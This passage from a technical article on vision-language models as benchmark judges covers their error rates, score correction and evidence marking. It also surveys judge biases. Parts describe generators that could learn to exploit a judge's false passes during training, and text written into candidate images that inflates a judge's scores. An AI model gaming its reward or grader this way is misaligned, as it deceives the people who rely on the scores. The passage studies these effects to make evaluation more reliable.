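About a fifth of the unsolved mazes would then appear solved. *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models* therefore also counts how many prompts have at least two passes, since a single false pass can't meet that standard. In the maze example, requiring two passes would reduce the share of unsolved mazes that appear solved to about 2 percent. This helps less if the judge repeats the same mistake, and it also excludes mazes that the generator really solved only once.

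Bhatnagar measured the effect of selection directly. For each of 398 prompts, an image generator made 16 images, and a VLM chose the one with the highest probability of "Yes". A second VLM then judged the chosen images, along with single images from a version of the generator trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. The second VLM passed 41 of the 118 wrong images that the first had chosen (34.7 percent), compared with 18 of the 96 wrong images from the reinforcement-trained generator (18.8 percent).

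The VLM judge rated the images selected by the first VLM 0.5 points ahead of the trained generator's. People found the selected images correct for 70.4 percent of the prompts, which put them 5.5 points behind the trained generator. Two further VLM judges showed the same pattern as the first judge. The first VLM had probably selected wrong images that looked right to VLMs in general, and using a different model as the judge didn't prevent this.

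Training could exploit a judge's errors in a similar way. Suppose a generator draws clear routes and solves 20 mazes in 100. A judge with a false-pass rate of 2 percent and a false-fail rate of 10 percent would pass about 20 of those 100 images. If the judge also passed 30 percent of images with very faint lines, whatever route the lines took, the generator would earn more reward by drawing faint lines than by drawing clear routes. Training on the judge's verdicts would then raise the pass rate while the true success rate fell.

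Bhatnagar's experiment gives no sign that training taught the generator to produce more convincing mistakes, though this is only indirect evidence about VLM judges because the reward came from an object detector. A similar detector passed 9.4 percent of the trained generator's wrong images and 13.6 percent of the wrong selected images. But it also passed 89.7 percent of the trained generator's correct images, compared with 78.9 percent of the correct selected ones. As a result, the trained generator led by 10.8 points by the detector's verdicts, about twice the lead people found.

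The detector used for judging differed from the one used as the reward, so tricks that worked only on the reward detector could have gone unnoticed. Bhatnagar also cites several studies in which image quality fell while an automatic reward rose. To test reference-based judges directly, researchers could train a generator on a judge's verdicts and have people grade images from before and after training. If the false-pass rate rose, the generator would have learned to exploit the judge. Until there is such evidence, it makes sense to follow Bhatnagar's advice and evaluate a trained generator with a different kind of judge from the one that supplied the reward, or have people check the images.

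### Correcting the score

If a judge's error rates are known, a simple formula can remove their average effect from a benchmark score. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied it to AI judges:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

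The observed rate is the share of images that the judge passes, and the true rate is the share that people would accept. Sensitivity is the share of right images that the judge passes (1 minus the false-fail rate). Specificity is the share of wrong images that it fails (1 minus the false-pass rate). The denominator is $J$.

The formula comes from counting the two sources of passes. If $\theta$ is the true rate, the judge's score is expected to be

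$$\text{observed rate} = \theta \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \theta)(1 - \text{specificity}).$$

Solving this for $\theta$ gives the correction. For the puzzle judge, sensitivity was 67 / 75, or 0.893, and specificity was 202 / 205, or 0.985. The table shows the score the judge would give generators of different quality if these rates stayed the same.

| True share of right images | Judge's score |
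|---|---|
| 2% | 3.2% |
| 12% | 12% |
| 50% | 45.4% |
| 80% | 71.8% |

The judge is strict, but it overstates the scores of generators whose true score is below about 12 percent. These generators produce so many wrong images that the few it passes outnumber the correct images it fails. Above 12 percent, the judge understates the score. It also shrinks all gaps between generators to 88 percent of their true size, so the 78-point gap between the first and last rows appears as less than 69 points.

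The corrected score needs a confidence interval that includes uncertainty about the judge. Lee and colleagues give an approximate variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\hat\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \hat\theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0 + q_1 - 1)^2}$$

Here $p$ is the observed rate over $n$ images and $\hat\theta$ is the corrected rate. The judge's specificity $q_0$ is estimated from $m_0$ images that people called wrong, and its sensitivity $q_1$ from $m_1$ images that people called right. The first term is the uncertainty from testing a limited number of images, and the other two are the uncertainty from having a limited number of human labels. Lee and colleagues also adjust the interval slightly, which makes it more accurate when the samples are small.

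If the puzzle judge passes half of a new generator's 280 images, the corrected score is 55 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 48 to 64 percent. More puzzles would narrow the interval, but with the existing human labels it could never be much narrower than 5 points either side, mainly because the estimate of sensitivity is based on only 75 right images.

Lee and colleagues show that choosing the mix of human-graded images well can narrow the interval. With the puzzle judge's error rates and a score of 25 percent, their rule gives about equal numbers of right and wrong images, instead of 75 right and 205 wrong. The extra right images should come from a source that doesn't depend on the judge's verdict, such as more human-graded images. Adding only images the judge had already passed would make its sensitivity look too high.

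### When the correction fails

The correction is unreliable when there are few human labels or the judge is poor. Dividing by $J$ magnifies every error in the estimates, so at a $J$ of 0.1, a one-point error in the observed rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate. Lee and colleagues give an example with a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7 and an observed rate of 30 percent. Narrowing the interval to a total width of less than 10 points in that case takes about 200 human-graded examples, even with unlimited test data.

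If the judge is poor, it can be better to use the human grades alone. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches for the same number of human labels, assuming that the judge could grade an unlimited number of answers. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to exceed about 0.85 for the judge to reduce the uncertainty, and they have to be higher still if the model being graded is very strong or very weak. They tested seven text judges on human preferences between chatbot answers, and none was good enough. The puzzle judge would be good enough, and by the same calculation it would roughly halve the standard error for a generator like Nano Banana Pro.

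Error rates can also differ between generators, which is a harder problem. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if a new generator gets more or fewer images right, as long as the judge's error rates on right images and on wrong images stay the same. Bhatnagar's results show how the correction can fail when those rates change. Correcting the selected images' score with the VLM judge's error rates on the trained generator would give 76.5 percent, slightly above the trained generator's 75.9 percent, but people put the selected images at 70.4 percent. The correction would therefore rank the selected images above the trained generator when they should be below it.

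*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found larger failures with text judges. It compared two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions with known answers. The table shows Gemma's lead in percentage points when Mistral Large was the judge.

| | True lead | Raw verdicts | Corrected with shared error rates | Corrected separately (PPI++) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
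| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |

In biology, the judge's $J$ was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. The raw verdicts ranked the two models in the wrong order, and the shared correction made the error much larger. The 95 percent intervals for both estimates excluded zero, so the wrong result would have appeared statistically significant.

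PPI++ uses separate human labels for each model. It starts with the share of answers that people accepted in a labelled sample, then adjusts that share using the difference between the judge's scores on the full test and on the sample. When the judge is poor, PPI++ relies mostly on the human labels and avoids dividing by a tiny $J$. In biology, its estimate had the right direction but exaggerated the lead, so Fiedler advises caution with any estimate from such a poor judge.

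Jain and colleagues had more success with shared error rates. They combined the verdicts of all 14 judges on all 14 models and looked for the error rates and model scores that together best explained those verdicts. With human labels for five models, the largest error was 1.2 percentage points. But all six models with human labels had true scores between 86 and 96 percent, so the result is weak evidence that the method would work for generators as different as those in the puzzle test.

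Fiedler recommends reporting whether scores are raw or corrected, how many human labels the correction uses, and whether those labels come from every model in the comparison. Researchers should also publish sensitivity, specificity and $J$, with confidence intervals, and the difference in $J$ between models. Correcting all models with the same rates can be misleading even when the interval for that difference includes zero. This happened in mathematics, where the shared correction wrongly showed one model ahead of another.

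For an image benchmark, this means having people grade a sample from each generator, especially when the scores are close. Chen and colleagues graded only Nano Banana Pro's images, so using the rates from those images to correct other generators' scores would be a guess. If researchers can't afford to grade images from every generator, they should at least check a few dozen passes and fails from the strongest and weakest, and avoid ranking generators whose scores differ by only a few points.

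## What the judge fails to see, and how marking the evidence helps

A judge can only fail an image for an error it detects, and many errors in generated images are small. A VLM cuts each image into small squares and turns each square into a visual token, a long list of numbers that it processes much as it processes a word. If the squares are 32 pixels wide, an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens. A gap in a maze wall measuring 4 by 4 pixels takes up 1.6 percent of one square. The token can encode that detail, but VLMs learn largely from images paired with text, and captions rarely mention a gap that small. Many systems also shrink large images first, which makes the gap even smaller.

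Comparing two images is harder than looking at one. Image generators often redraw the whole maze, so the candidate's maze may be slightly larger than the reference's or a few pixels further left. The same junction then falls across different squares in the two images and produces different tokens, even though nothing important has changed. The judge has to distinguish these differences from a wrong turn.

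### Lost details and lost lines

Before Chen and colleagues tested image generators on puzzles, they built a larger test in which VLMs answer 388 visual questions in words. In January 2026 the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7 percent, while 16 adults averaged 94.1 percent. Some of the widest gaps were on the skills a judge needs.

| Task | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find identical figures | 80.0% | 14.7% | 8.8% |
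| Find the odd one out | 87.5% | 56.3% | 9.4% |
| Follow tangled lines to their ends | 89.5% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Count blocks in a 3D stack | 100% | 20.5% | 15.9% |

In one question, Gemini 3 Pro had to choose the piece that fitted a gap in a hexagonal pattern. It described the options in words, saying one had a "shoulder" and another a narrow "neck", and picked the wrong piece because these words didn't capture the exact outline. In another question, tangled lines joined three pieces of rubbish to three coloured bins. The model switched lines where they crossed and matched two pieces to each other's bins. A judge that made the same mistake on a metro map could pass a wrong route or fail a correct one.

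Chen and colleagues call the cause a "verbalization bottleneck". In their view, VLMs translate an image into language before reasoning about it and lose whatever is hard to put into words, such as the exact curve of an edge. This explanation is plausible, but they inferred it from what the models wrote on questions the models got wrong and did not measure it. A model can also still use the visual tokens while it writes, so it does not have to rely on its own description.

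A training experiment gives this explanation some support. Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL on 1,400 similar questions, rewarding correct answers. Its accuracy rose by about 6 percentage points in each of the other three categories but fell from 10.8 to 9.6 percent on following lines and paths. That drop is too small to mean much, but the lack of improvement fits the idea that longer written reasoning does little for a task that is hard to describe. Larger models were not reliably better either. Among the thinking versions of Qwen3-VL, the smallest (4 billion parameters) got 28.3 percent of the mazes right, while the largest (235 billion) got 11.7 percent.

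Scores have since risen sharply. Kimi (2026), the model brand of the Chinese company Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and published results for several models that could run Python code during the same test. Claude Fable 5 scored 90.5 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol 88.9 percent and Kimi K3 85.7 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 81.2 percent, compared with 14.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 in January without the emphasis on code.

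Part of the gain comes from newer models, and part probably comes from the code they can run. A model with Python can enlarge part of an image, count the pixels of one colour, or convert a maze into a grid and find the route with a standard search algorithm, so these figures don't show how much the models' vision has improved. A benchmark judge without tools may not see as well as the scores suggest.

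### Why checking is easier than solving

The puzzle judge agreed closely with people, even though the best VLM at the time could solve only about half of such puzzles. The reference image explains much of this. Gemini 3 Pro counted the blocks in a stack correctly about a fifth of the time, but a judge with a reference only has to check whether the number written on the candidate matches the number on the reference.

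Mazes keep more of their difficulty when judged, because the judge still has to follow a line, but the judge has less to do than a solver. A maze with ten junctions and two choices at each has up to 1,024 possible sequences of turns. A solver may have to explore many of them, while the judge only has to compare ten turns.

A badly wrong route also gives the judge several chances to notice. If a judge spots each difference with a probability of 60 percent, and its chances are independent, it misses a route that differs in one place 40 percent of the time. It misses a route that differs in five places only about 1 percent of the time:

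$$0.4^5 \approx 0.01.$$

The judge is therefore most likely to wrongly pass a candidate that follows the reference almost everywhere but cuts through a single wall. As generators improve, more of their wrong images will probably look like this, so a judge's false-pass rate could rise even if the judge hasn't changed.

### How often judges miss planted flaws

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on small errors added on purpose. Its benchmark, FOCUS, has more than 4,000 altered outputs and 40 kinds of alteration. Part of it tests judges of generated images, and part tests judges of written answers about images.

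For the image part, the researchers took 750 prompts from existing benchmarks and had Nano Banana Pro generate a good image for each. Gemini 3.1 Pro then wrote an instruction for adding one flaw, and Nano Banana Pro followed it to edit the image. A red car might turn blue, a shadow might point towards the light, or the sign on a café might read "COEFEE". People compared every edited image with the original. They kept the flaws that were subtle but deserved a lower score, discarded those that were too obvious or made no sense, and set aside harmless edits that still fitted the prompt. The written answers, based on 600 questions, went through a similar process.

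Khan and colleagues tested four judges with three grading methods. A judge either scored one output alone, chose the better of the original and the flawed version, or scored the flawed version with the original as a reference. The researchers also asked the judges to assess predefined aspects of the output separately.

The definition of a miss depends on the method. When a judge scores outputs alone, it misses a flaw if it gives the flawed version the same score as the original. In a comparison, it misses the flaw if it fails to choose the original, so a tie counts as a miss. With a reference, it misses the flaw if it gives the flawed version a perfect score. Comparisons between methods are therefore only rough.

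| Judge | Images: scored alone | Images: scored alone, by aspect | Images: better of two, by aspect | Images: scored with reference | Text answers: scored with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.2% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 21.7% | 15.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.6% | 34.0% | 24.4% | 30.0% | 18.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.1% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 27.9% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 54.8% | 46.5% | 25.9% | 27.8% | 21.8% |

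The judges missed about half of the flaws in images when they had no reference and no list of aspects. Under the same conditions, they missed 32 to 44 percent of the flaws in text answers.

Grading with a reference lowered the judges' miss rate on images to 22–30 percent. The rate was 32–36 percent when they simply chose between two images, and only choosing by aspect did better than grading with a reference. Still, this was close to a best case for a reference, because the two images were almost identical apart from the flaw.

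In most of these misses, the judge seems not to have seen the flaw at all. Khan and colleagues had another model check the Gemini judge's explanations for any mention of an error, but this caught only a few more of the flaws. Giving the judges more room to reason didn't reliably help on images either. Errors of physics and common sense were the hardest to catch when the judge had no reference. With a reference, misspelled or garbled text was especially hard to catch, which is worrying for diagrams that depend on their labels.

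The harmless edits raise a different concern. A good judge should give these images full marks, but with a reference the four judges gave a perfect score to only 30 to 36 percent of them. If a perfect score is treated as a yes, Gemini 3.1 Pro has a false-pass rate of 21.7 percent and a false-fail rate of 69.6 percent. Its Youden's $J$ is then

$$1 - 0.217 - 0.696 = 0.087,$$

and the other three judges do slightly worse. They deducted points for most changes, whether or not the changes mattered.

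This reading of the results is harsh. A perfect score is a strict standard, and the harmless edits were originally attempts to introduce a flaw, so some may be borderline. The prompts were also mostly open-ended, unlike a maze with one solution, where the criterion can specify the only difference that matters. But the result suggests that a reference can make a judge more sensitive to changes without making it much better at distinguishing errors from harmless changes.

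A further experiment supports the same conclusion. Khan and colleagues replaced each reference image with a newly generated one that was also correct but looked different. Misses on images fell from 21.7 to 16.5 percent for Gemini and from 27.8 to 17.3 percent for Qwen. On text answers, both judges missed slightly more when the reference was reworded. The researchers conclude that image judges benefit from references that are correct but visually different. However, the judges may simply have deducted more points because the images looked less alike, in which case they would also have marked down harmless edits. Testing the harmless edits against the new references would show whether this happened.

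### Marking the evidence

A benchmark can ask the judge to do less at a time instead of asking it to look harder. Hu, Bell and Zheng do this in *GenOlympiad*, where 557 of the 801 very hard prompts require the judge to mark its evidence on the image. Claude Opus 5 wrote an evaluation program for each task from human instructions. The judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small and cheap VLM. For a counting question, the procedure is roughly as follows.

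1. The judge locates the objects, and the program draws a box around each one. The judge doesn't learn how many there should be, because that number is the answer.
2. The judge looks at the marked image and confirms whether each box really contains the object.
3. If the marks are wrong, the judge tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.
4. The judge reads one simple fact from each marked object.
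5. The program records the facts and does all the counting and arithmetic.

The marks depend on the question. One prompt asks for a compass on a boat, with its needle pointing towards the setting sun. The program draws a line extending the needle and outlines the sun. The judge confirms that both marks fit, and the program calculates whether the line meets the outline.

The prompt for 23 dice whose top faces add up to 131 shows why the steps matter. Imagine that a generator gets it right, with 18 sixes, three fives and two fours:

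$$18 \times 6 + 3 \times 5 + 2 \times 4 = 131.$$

Two of the sixes touch, and on the first attempt the judge puts a single box around both. Without a check on the boxes, the program would record 22 dice and a total of 125, and a correct image would fail on both the count and the total. When the judge inspects that box, it should see two dice and reject the box. On the second attempt, it gives each die its own box. The judge then reads the 23 top faces one at a time, the program records 23 dice and a total of 131, and the image passes.

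Confirming each box catches misplaced boxes but won't reveal a die that has no box, so the judge should also check the marked image for unmarked dice.

The readings have to be very accurate too. If the judge reads each die correctly 99 percent of the time, with independent errors, it gets all 23 right only 79 percent of the time:

$$0.99^{23} \approx 0.79.$$

About a fifth of perfect images would then fail on the sum, unless two mistakes cancelled out. Marking lets a person find such a mistake quickly, because the program saves each die's position and number. With only a "no" to the question "do these dice add up to 131?", the person would have to check the whole image again.

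### What the test of marking shows

Hu, Bell and Zheng compared the judge's answers with those of 41 people on images from five generators, taking the majority answer of three people for each question. On 117 hard questions that needed marks, the judge agreed with the majority 68.4 percent of the time when asked directly and 91.5 percent of the time with the evidence marked, which reduced disagreements from 37 to 10. The 95 percent confidence intervals, about 60 to 76 percent and 85 to 95 percent, do not overlap, so the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance.

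The test doesn't show which part of the procedure contributed most to the gain, because it introduced marking, checking, retrying, smaller questions and arithmetic done by a program all at once. For the dice, the program's addition might account for much of the improvement, since a small VLM can easily make mistakes when adding 23 numbers. For the compass, the drawn line probably matters more.

People answered the same small questions as the judge, and the same program worked out from their answers whether the dice added up to 131. This is a fair test of whether the judge reads images as people do. It can't reveal a mistake in the program, such as too generous a tolerance for the compass needle, because that mistake would affect the people's results and the judge's equally.

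Over all 365 questions in the study, easy ones included, these were the results.

| | Humans: yes | Humans: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: yes | 174 | 4 | 178 |
| Judge: no | 13 | 174 | 187 |
| Total | 187 | 178 | 365 |

The false-pass rate was 2.2 percent and the false-fail rate was 7.0 percent, so the procedure was somewhat strict. We would expect this from the dice example, because almost any misreading of a correct image turns a yes into a no, while a wrong image passes only if the misreading happens to produce the right number.

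None of this used a reference image, but the method should work with one. Under the instructions for writing the evaluation programs, if the correct answer has a fixed shape, the program should draw that shape over the image and ask whether the two match. For a maze, the program could draw the reference route over the candidate and ask the judge about one junction at a time. It would first have to align the two images, and it would still need a check for broken walls.

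### Costs and missing results

Marking makes grading take much more computation. Hu, Bell and Zheng report that the judge reads images 59.5 times on average for each candidate. For the dice, one request to locate them, 23 to confirm the boxes and 23 to read the faces would make 47, before any retries. At the average rate, grading one generator on all 801 tasks takes nearly 48,000 readings, and grading the 2,520 images in Chen and colleagues' puzzle test would take about 150,000.

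This is affordable mainly because each reading is simple enough for a cheap model. It would be wasteful for puzzles where the judge only has to see which option is circled. A sensible compromise is to mark the evidence only where an ordinary verdict has proved unreliable. *GenOlympiad* does this by exempting counts of ten or fewer from marking.

A less obvious drawback is that some images never get a score. If the judge can't produce acceptable marks within the allowed attempts, the program leaves the task out of that generator's results. This can happen when objects are tiny, overlap, blend into the background or look nothing like what the program was designed to handle.

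Marking fails more often on images from weaker generators. Across 25 systems, the rank correlation between the failure rate and the strict score was −0.92. Weak generators probably draw more blurred and tangled objects, and many of those images would also be wrong. Dropping the images where marking fails would make weak generators look better than they are.

The invented figures below show the size this effect could have on a test of 100 tasks, if every dropped image is wrong.

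| | Strong generator | Weak generator |
|---|---|---|
| Right images | 24 | 5 |
| Dropped images | 10 | 40 |
| True score | 24% | 5% |
| Published score | 24 of 90, or 26.7% | 5 of 60, or 8.3% |

The strong generator solves 4.8 times as many tasks, but its published score is only 3.2 times as high. The bias can also go the other way. Hu, Bell and Zheng point out that a correct picture of a crowded scene may be impossible to mark because the objects overlap. Dropping that picture removes a success from the generator's score.

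Researchers can show how much the dropped images could affect a score by publishing two more figures, one counting them all as wrong and the other counting them all as right. These would be 24 and 34 percent for the strong generator above, and 5 and 45 percent for the weak one. Ranges this wide would show that people need to grade some of the dropped images. Comparing the generators only on tasks where both have scores would still remove the weak generator's worst images, even though it seems fairer.

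### Other ways to help the judge see

Code execution is the most general aid, because the judge can choose what to measure. Kimi tested five models with and without Python on ZeroBench, a set of very hard visual questions, and counted a question as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. Python raised scores by 17 to 23 percentage points. Claude Fable 5, for example, went from 23 to 46 percent. The same models gained only 5 to 9 points on questions about scientific charts, but they had less room to improve there.

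These models were answering questions rather than judging images, and a judge usually gets one attempt instead of five. Still, code can measure much in a candidate image, such as the length of a bar or the number of red pixels that touch a wall. But the judge may write bad code and rely on the result. If the program looks for pure red and the generator drew the route in dark orange, the judge may conclude that there is no route. Saving the code with the verdict lets people find such mistakes.

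Cropping and zooming deal most directly with the shortage of tokens. If the judge cuts out a section a quarter of the maze's width and height and enlarges it to full size, the 4-pixel gap becomes 16 pixels wide and fills a quarter of one square instead of 1.6 percent. Enlarging gives the same pixels sixteen times as many tokens, though it adds no new information. But a crop hides where a corridor leads, so the judge can check a wall this way more easily than a whole route. Cropping is one of the operations in *GenOlympiad*, but Hu, Bell and Zheng did not measure its effect separately, so its share of their improvement is unknown.

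A difference map could show the judge where to crop. A program subtracts the candidate from the reference and highlights the places where they differ, which takes almost no compute. This works well if the generator left the original pixels unchanged, as Chen and colleagues tell generators to do. If the generator redrew the maze slightly to one side, the map highlights every wall and is useless until the program has aligned the images. Even then, it has the same weakness as the pixel-by-pixel measure, because a thicker line produces a larger highlighted area than a broken wall. The map is therefore better used as a list of places to inspect than as evidence of an error, and a judge that treats it as evidence could produce many false fails.

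Specialist vision models do one job, such as finding objects or reading text, and always give the same answer for the same image. *GenEval* relies on object detectors. Hu, Bell and Zheng mention MathGen, a newer benchmark of mathematical images, which extracts text and angles with text recognition and contour detection. Bhatnagar's experiment showed that adding a detector to a VLM judge can prevent many false passes but also cause more false fails.

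A detector is a good choice when the objects are ordinary and the question is narrow. It is much less useful for a reversed novelty compass or a molecule drawn in an unusual style, which the VLM's broader knowledge helps it recognise. A detector can also propose boxes, which the VLM can confirm and a program can count. This would avoid some of the 59.5 readings while keeping the checks.

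## Biases from features that should not matter

A judge is biased if its verdict changes when something irrelevant to correctness changes, even if it detects every detail of the image. For example, a judge has a colour bias if it passes a correct maze route drawn in red but fails the same route drawn in green.

### Measuring a bias

Researchers usually test for these biases with counterfactuals. They change one feature of the input, hold the rest fixed, and count the verdicts that flip. Suppose they recolour the routes in 200 candidate images and 16 verdicts flip, 13 from yes to no and 3 from no to yes. When they send the judge the original images a second time, 5 verdicts flip with no change to the input. The new colour therefore accounts for roughly 11 flips and mostly makes the judge stricter. The benchmark score would fall by only 5 points, because the 3 flips to yes offset 3 of the 13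 flips to no.

The test should include both right and wrong images, to show whether the flips add false passes or false fails.

The change also has to be irrelevant to the correct verdict. Brightening a maze could wash out a faint line, and the judge would then be right to fail the image. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, Huang, Song and Chen (2026) tested judges of edited images with 1,196 edits and 13 changes to the images, the prompt or the order of presentation. People checked 30 examples of each image change to see whether the edit itself still looked the same. They thought that adding an enlarged inset of the edited area made the edit look at least slightly different in 11 of the 30 examples, so the researchers left that change out of their totals.

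In a control test, re-saving every image without any visible change moved Gemini-3.5-Flash's rating of how well the edits followed the instruction by about 1.75 points on a 10-point scale. Telling the judge which model had made the edit moved the rating by 1.78 points, which would have looked like a large bias without the control.

### When an image is missing or replaced

Some changes to the input should alter the verdict, and a judge that doesn't react to them isn't using its evidence. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) tested 26 VLMs for this problem and for reacting to changes that shouldn't matter. Each judge received a question, an image and a written answer, and scored the answer from 1 to 10. The researchers then altered the input in one of nine ways and had the judge score it again. They built 1,804 test items, using images from 29 existing benchmarks.

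Five of the alterations remove or contradict something the judge needs, so the score should fall. If $y$ is the original score and $\hat{y}$ the score after the alteration, Bias-Deviation measures how far it falls:

$$\mathrm{BD} = \text{mean of } \frac{\max(y - \hat{y},\, 0)}{y - 1}, \quad \text{for items with } y > 1.$$

The other four alterations are irrelevant to the answer's quality, so the score should stay the same. Bias-Conformity measures how well it does:

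$$\mathrm{BC} = \text{mean of } 1 - \frac{|y - \hat{y}|}{\max(y - 1,\, 10 - y)}.$$

If an answer's score drops from 9 to 3 when the image is removed, its BD is 6 / 8, or 0.75. If the score drops from 9 to 7 after a harmless change, its BC is 1 − 2 / 8, also 0.75. A perfect judge would score close to 1 on both. A judge that gave every answer a 7 would have a perfect BC and a BD of zero, so neither measure is very informative without the other.

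| Alteration | Measure | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Black image instead of the real one | BD | 0.287 |
| Question removed | BD | 0.317 |
| Black image and no question | BD | 0.547 |
| Unrelated question | BD | 0.976 |
| Unrelated image | BD | 0.516 |
| Description of the image added to the question | BC | 0.856 |
| Unrelated image added to a text-only task | BC | 0.905 |
| Image rotated, recoloured or similar | BC | 0.835 |
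| Text from the question written on the image | BC | 0.874 |

The judges nearly always detected unrelated questions but were much worse at detecting problems with the image. When the image was black, the average score fell less than a third of the way to the minimum. The models differed widely.

| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image | Black image and no question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.912 | 0.955 | 0.988 |
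| Claude Opus 4.5, with thinking | 0.680 | 0.959 | 0.917 |
| o3 | 0.276 | 0.337 | 0.596 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.296 | 0.200 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.049 | 0.160 | 0.138 |

GPT-5.1 and o3 were strong reasoning models, so general ability doesn't guarantee that a judge checks its evidence. In one example, the researchers replaced a page of financial figures with a picture of elephants. The judge noted that the picture was unrelated, decided that this didn't matter, and graded the answer on whether its arithmetic was consistent. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

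These judges were grading text, which can sound right on its own. In a puzzle test, the candidate image corresponds to the written answer and the reference image to the evidence. A judge with the same fault would pass a neat line from entrance to exit without comparing it with the reference, and would give the same verdict if the reference were a black image or came from another maze.

This is the most serious bias for a judge of this design because the reference is there to determine the right answer. It can also go unnoticed. If most wrong candidates have obvious errors, such as broken lines or missing routes, a judge that ignores the reference will still agree with people most of the time.

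Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, found a similar weakness in judges that choose the better of two written answers about an image. Removing the image lowered GPT-4o's agreement with people's choices from 66.5 to 65.5 percent on one benchmark and from 61.1 to 57.9 percent on another. These small drops don't prove that the verdicts stayed the same, since many could have flipped in both directions. Counting the flips would give a clearer answer.

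### The order and labelling of images

Pairwise judgments can depend heavily on the order of the images. Huang and colleagues showed five judges pairs of edited images, then swapped which came first. Qwen3.5-Plus reversed 60.9 percent of its choices after the swap, compared with 10.5 percent when it saw the same pair again in the same order. GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.5-Flash kept about 85 and 90 percent of their choices after the swap.

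A yes/no judge sees only one candidate, so it can't favour the first of two, and these figures can't predict how often its verdict would flip. It could still confuse the reference with the candidate, or give more weight to whichever image comes last. To test for this, researchers can swap the positions of the two images, correct the labels in the prompt, and ask again. For a maze, they can also swap the roles, so that the candidate becomes the reference. Whether two routes match doesn't depend on which one is the reference, so if the verdict changes, one of the two verdicts is wrong. The role swap only works when both drawings are clear, because the puzzle judge has to fail a vague candidate.

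Claims in the prompt about an image can also bias the judge. When Huang and colleagues added a sentence claiming that earlier reviewers had rated an edit very highly, all five judges raised their ratings. The rating for editing quality rose by 0.41 to 0.62 points out of 10. In the pairwise test, the researchers told the judges that 90 percent of people preferred one of the images. When people had actually rejected that image, the judges' agreement with people fell by 19 to 29 percentage points. Naming the model that made each edit had no consistent effect.

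The prompt should not include earlier verdicts. If a second judge can see the first judge's answer while checking it, their agreement is only weak evidence that the answer is right. Labeling a reference image "correct answer" also puts a claim in the prompt, but a legitimate one.

### Visual polish and clutter

A judge shouldn't be more likely to pass a wrong route because it is beautifully drawn. Judgments of overall quality give some reason to worry about this. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson asked more than 40 AI researchers to compare pairs of generated images on six qualities and overall. The overall ratings correlated closely with the ratings for beauty, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the same pattern. But beauty is a legitimate part of overall quality, so this correlation doesn't show that either model mistakes a beautiful image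 for a correct one.

Direct tests suggest visual polish has a fairly small effect on judges' ratings. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, stronger colours never changed a judge's ratings by clearly more than the noise in them, and a filter that improved contrast, warmth and sharpness had only slight effects. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, tested eight older judges on how well generated images matched their prompts. A beauty filter on pictures of people raised the average score from four judges and lowered it from the other four. Brighter images usually scored a little higher.

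Clutter had a larger effect. Huang and colleagues placed a small sticker away from the edited area, covering at most 4 percent of the image. Ratings for editing quality fell by 0.82 to 1.41 points, which may be fair, since the sticker makes the picture worse. But ratings for following the instruction also fell, by 0.63 to 1.04 points, although the sticker had nothing to do with the instruction. A maze judge with this bias could reject a correct route because of a stray mark in the margin.

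None of these experiments used a yes/no judge with a reference image. To test one, researchers could prepare four versions of each maze solution: right and neat, right and rough, wrong and neat, and wrong and rough. The verdict should depend only on the route. If the judge passes 2 percent of the rough wrong routes and 12 percent of the neat wrong routes, neatness is causing false passes, even if the average false-pass rate of 7 percent looks acceptable.

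Boxes drawn on an image can also sway a judge. In the older tests by Hwang and colleagues, boxes around objects raised GPT-4o's average score for indoor scenes from 1.14 to 2.05. In the newer tests by Huang and colleagues, a box around the edited area mostly lowered scores, and it reduced agreement with people more consistently than three other changes tested on the same two sets of images. Grounding is less exposed to this bias if the judge only decides whether each box contains a die and a program does the counting. If the judge has to give an overall verdict on an image with boxes, someone should first check that harmless boxes don't change it.

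### Text inside the candidate image

Image generators can draw words, so a candidate image can contain claims about itself. Hwang and colleagues found that text in the image repeating the prompt raised scores more reliably than any other change they tried. Their 500 images came from DALL-E 3, and many were deliberately mismatched to their prompts. The text raised GPT-4.1's average scores by 4 to 7 percent, depending on the subject of the images, and GPT-4o's by 7.5 to 44 percent. The largest increase was half a point, from 1.14 to 1.64. A shift of that size would change a yes/no verdict only for images that were already close to passing.

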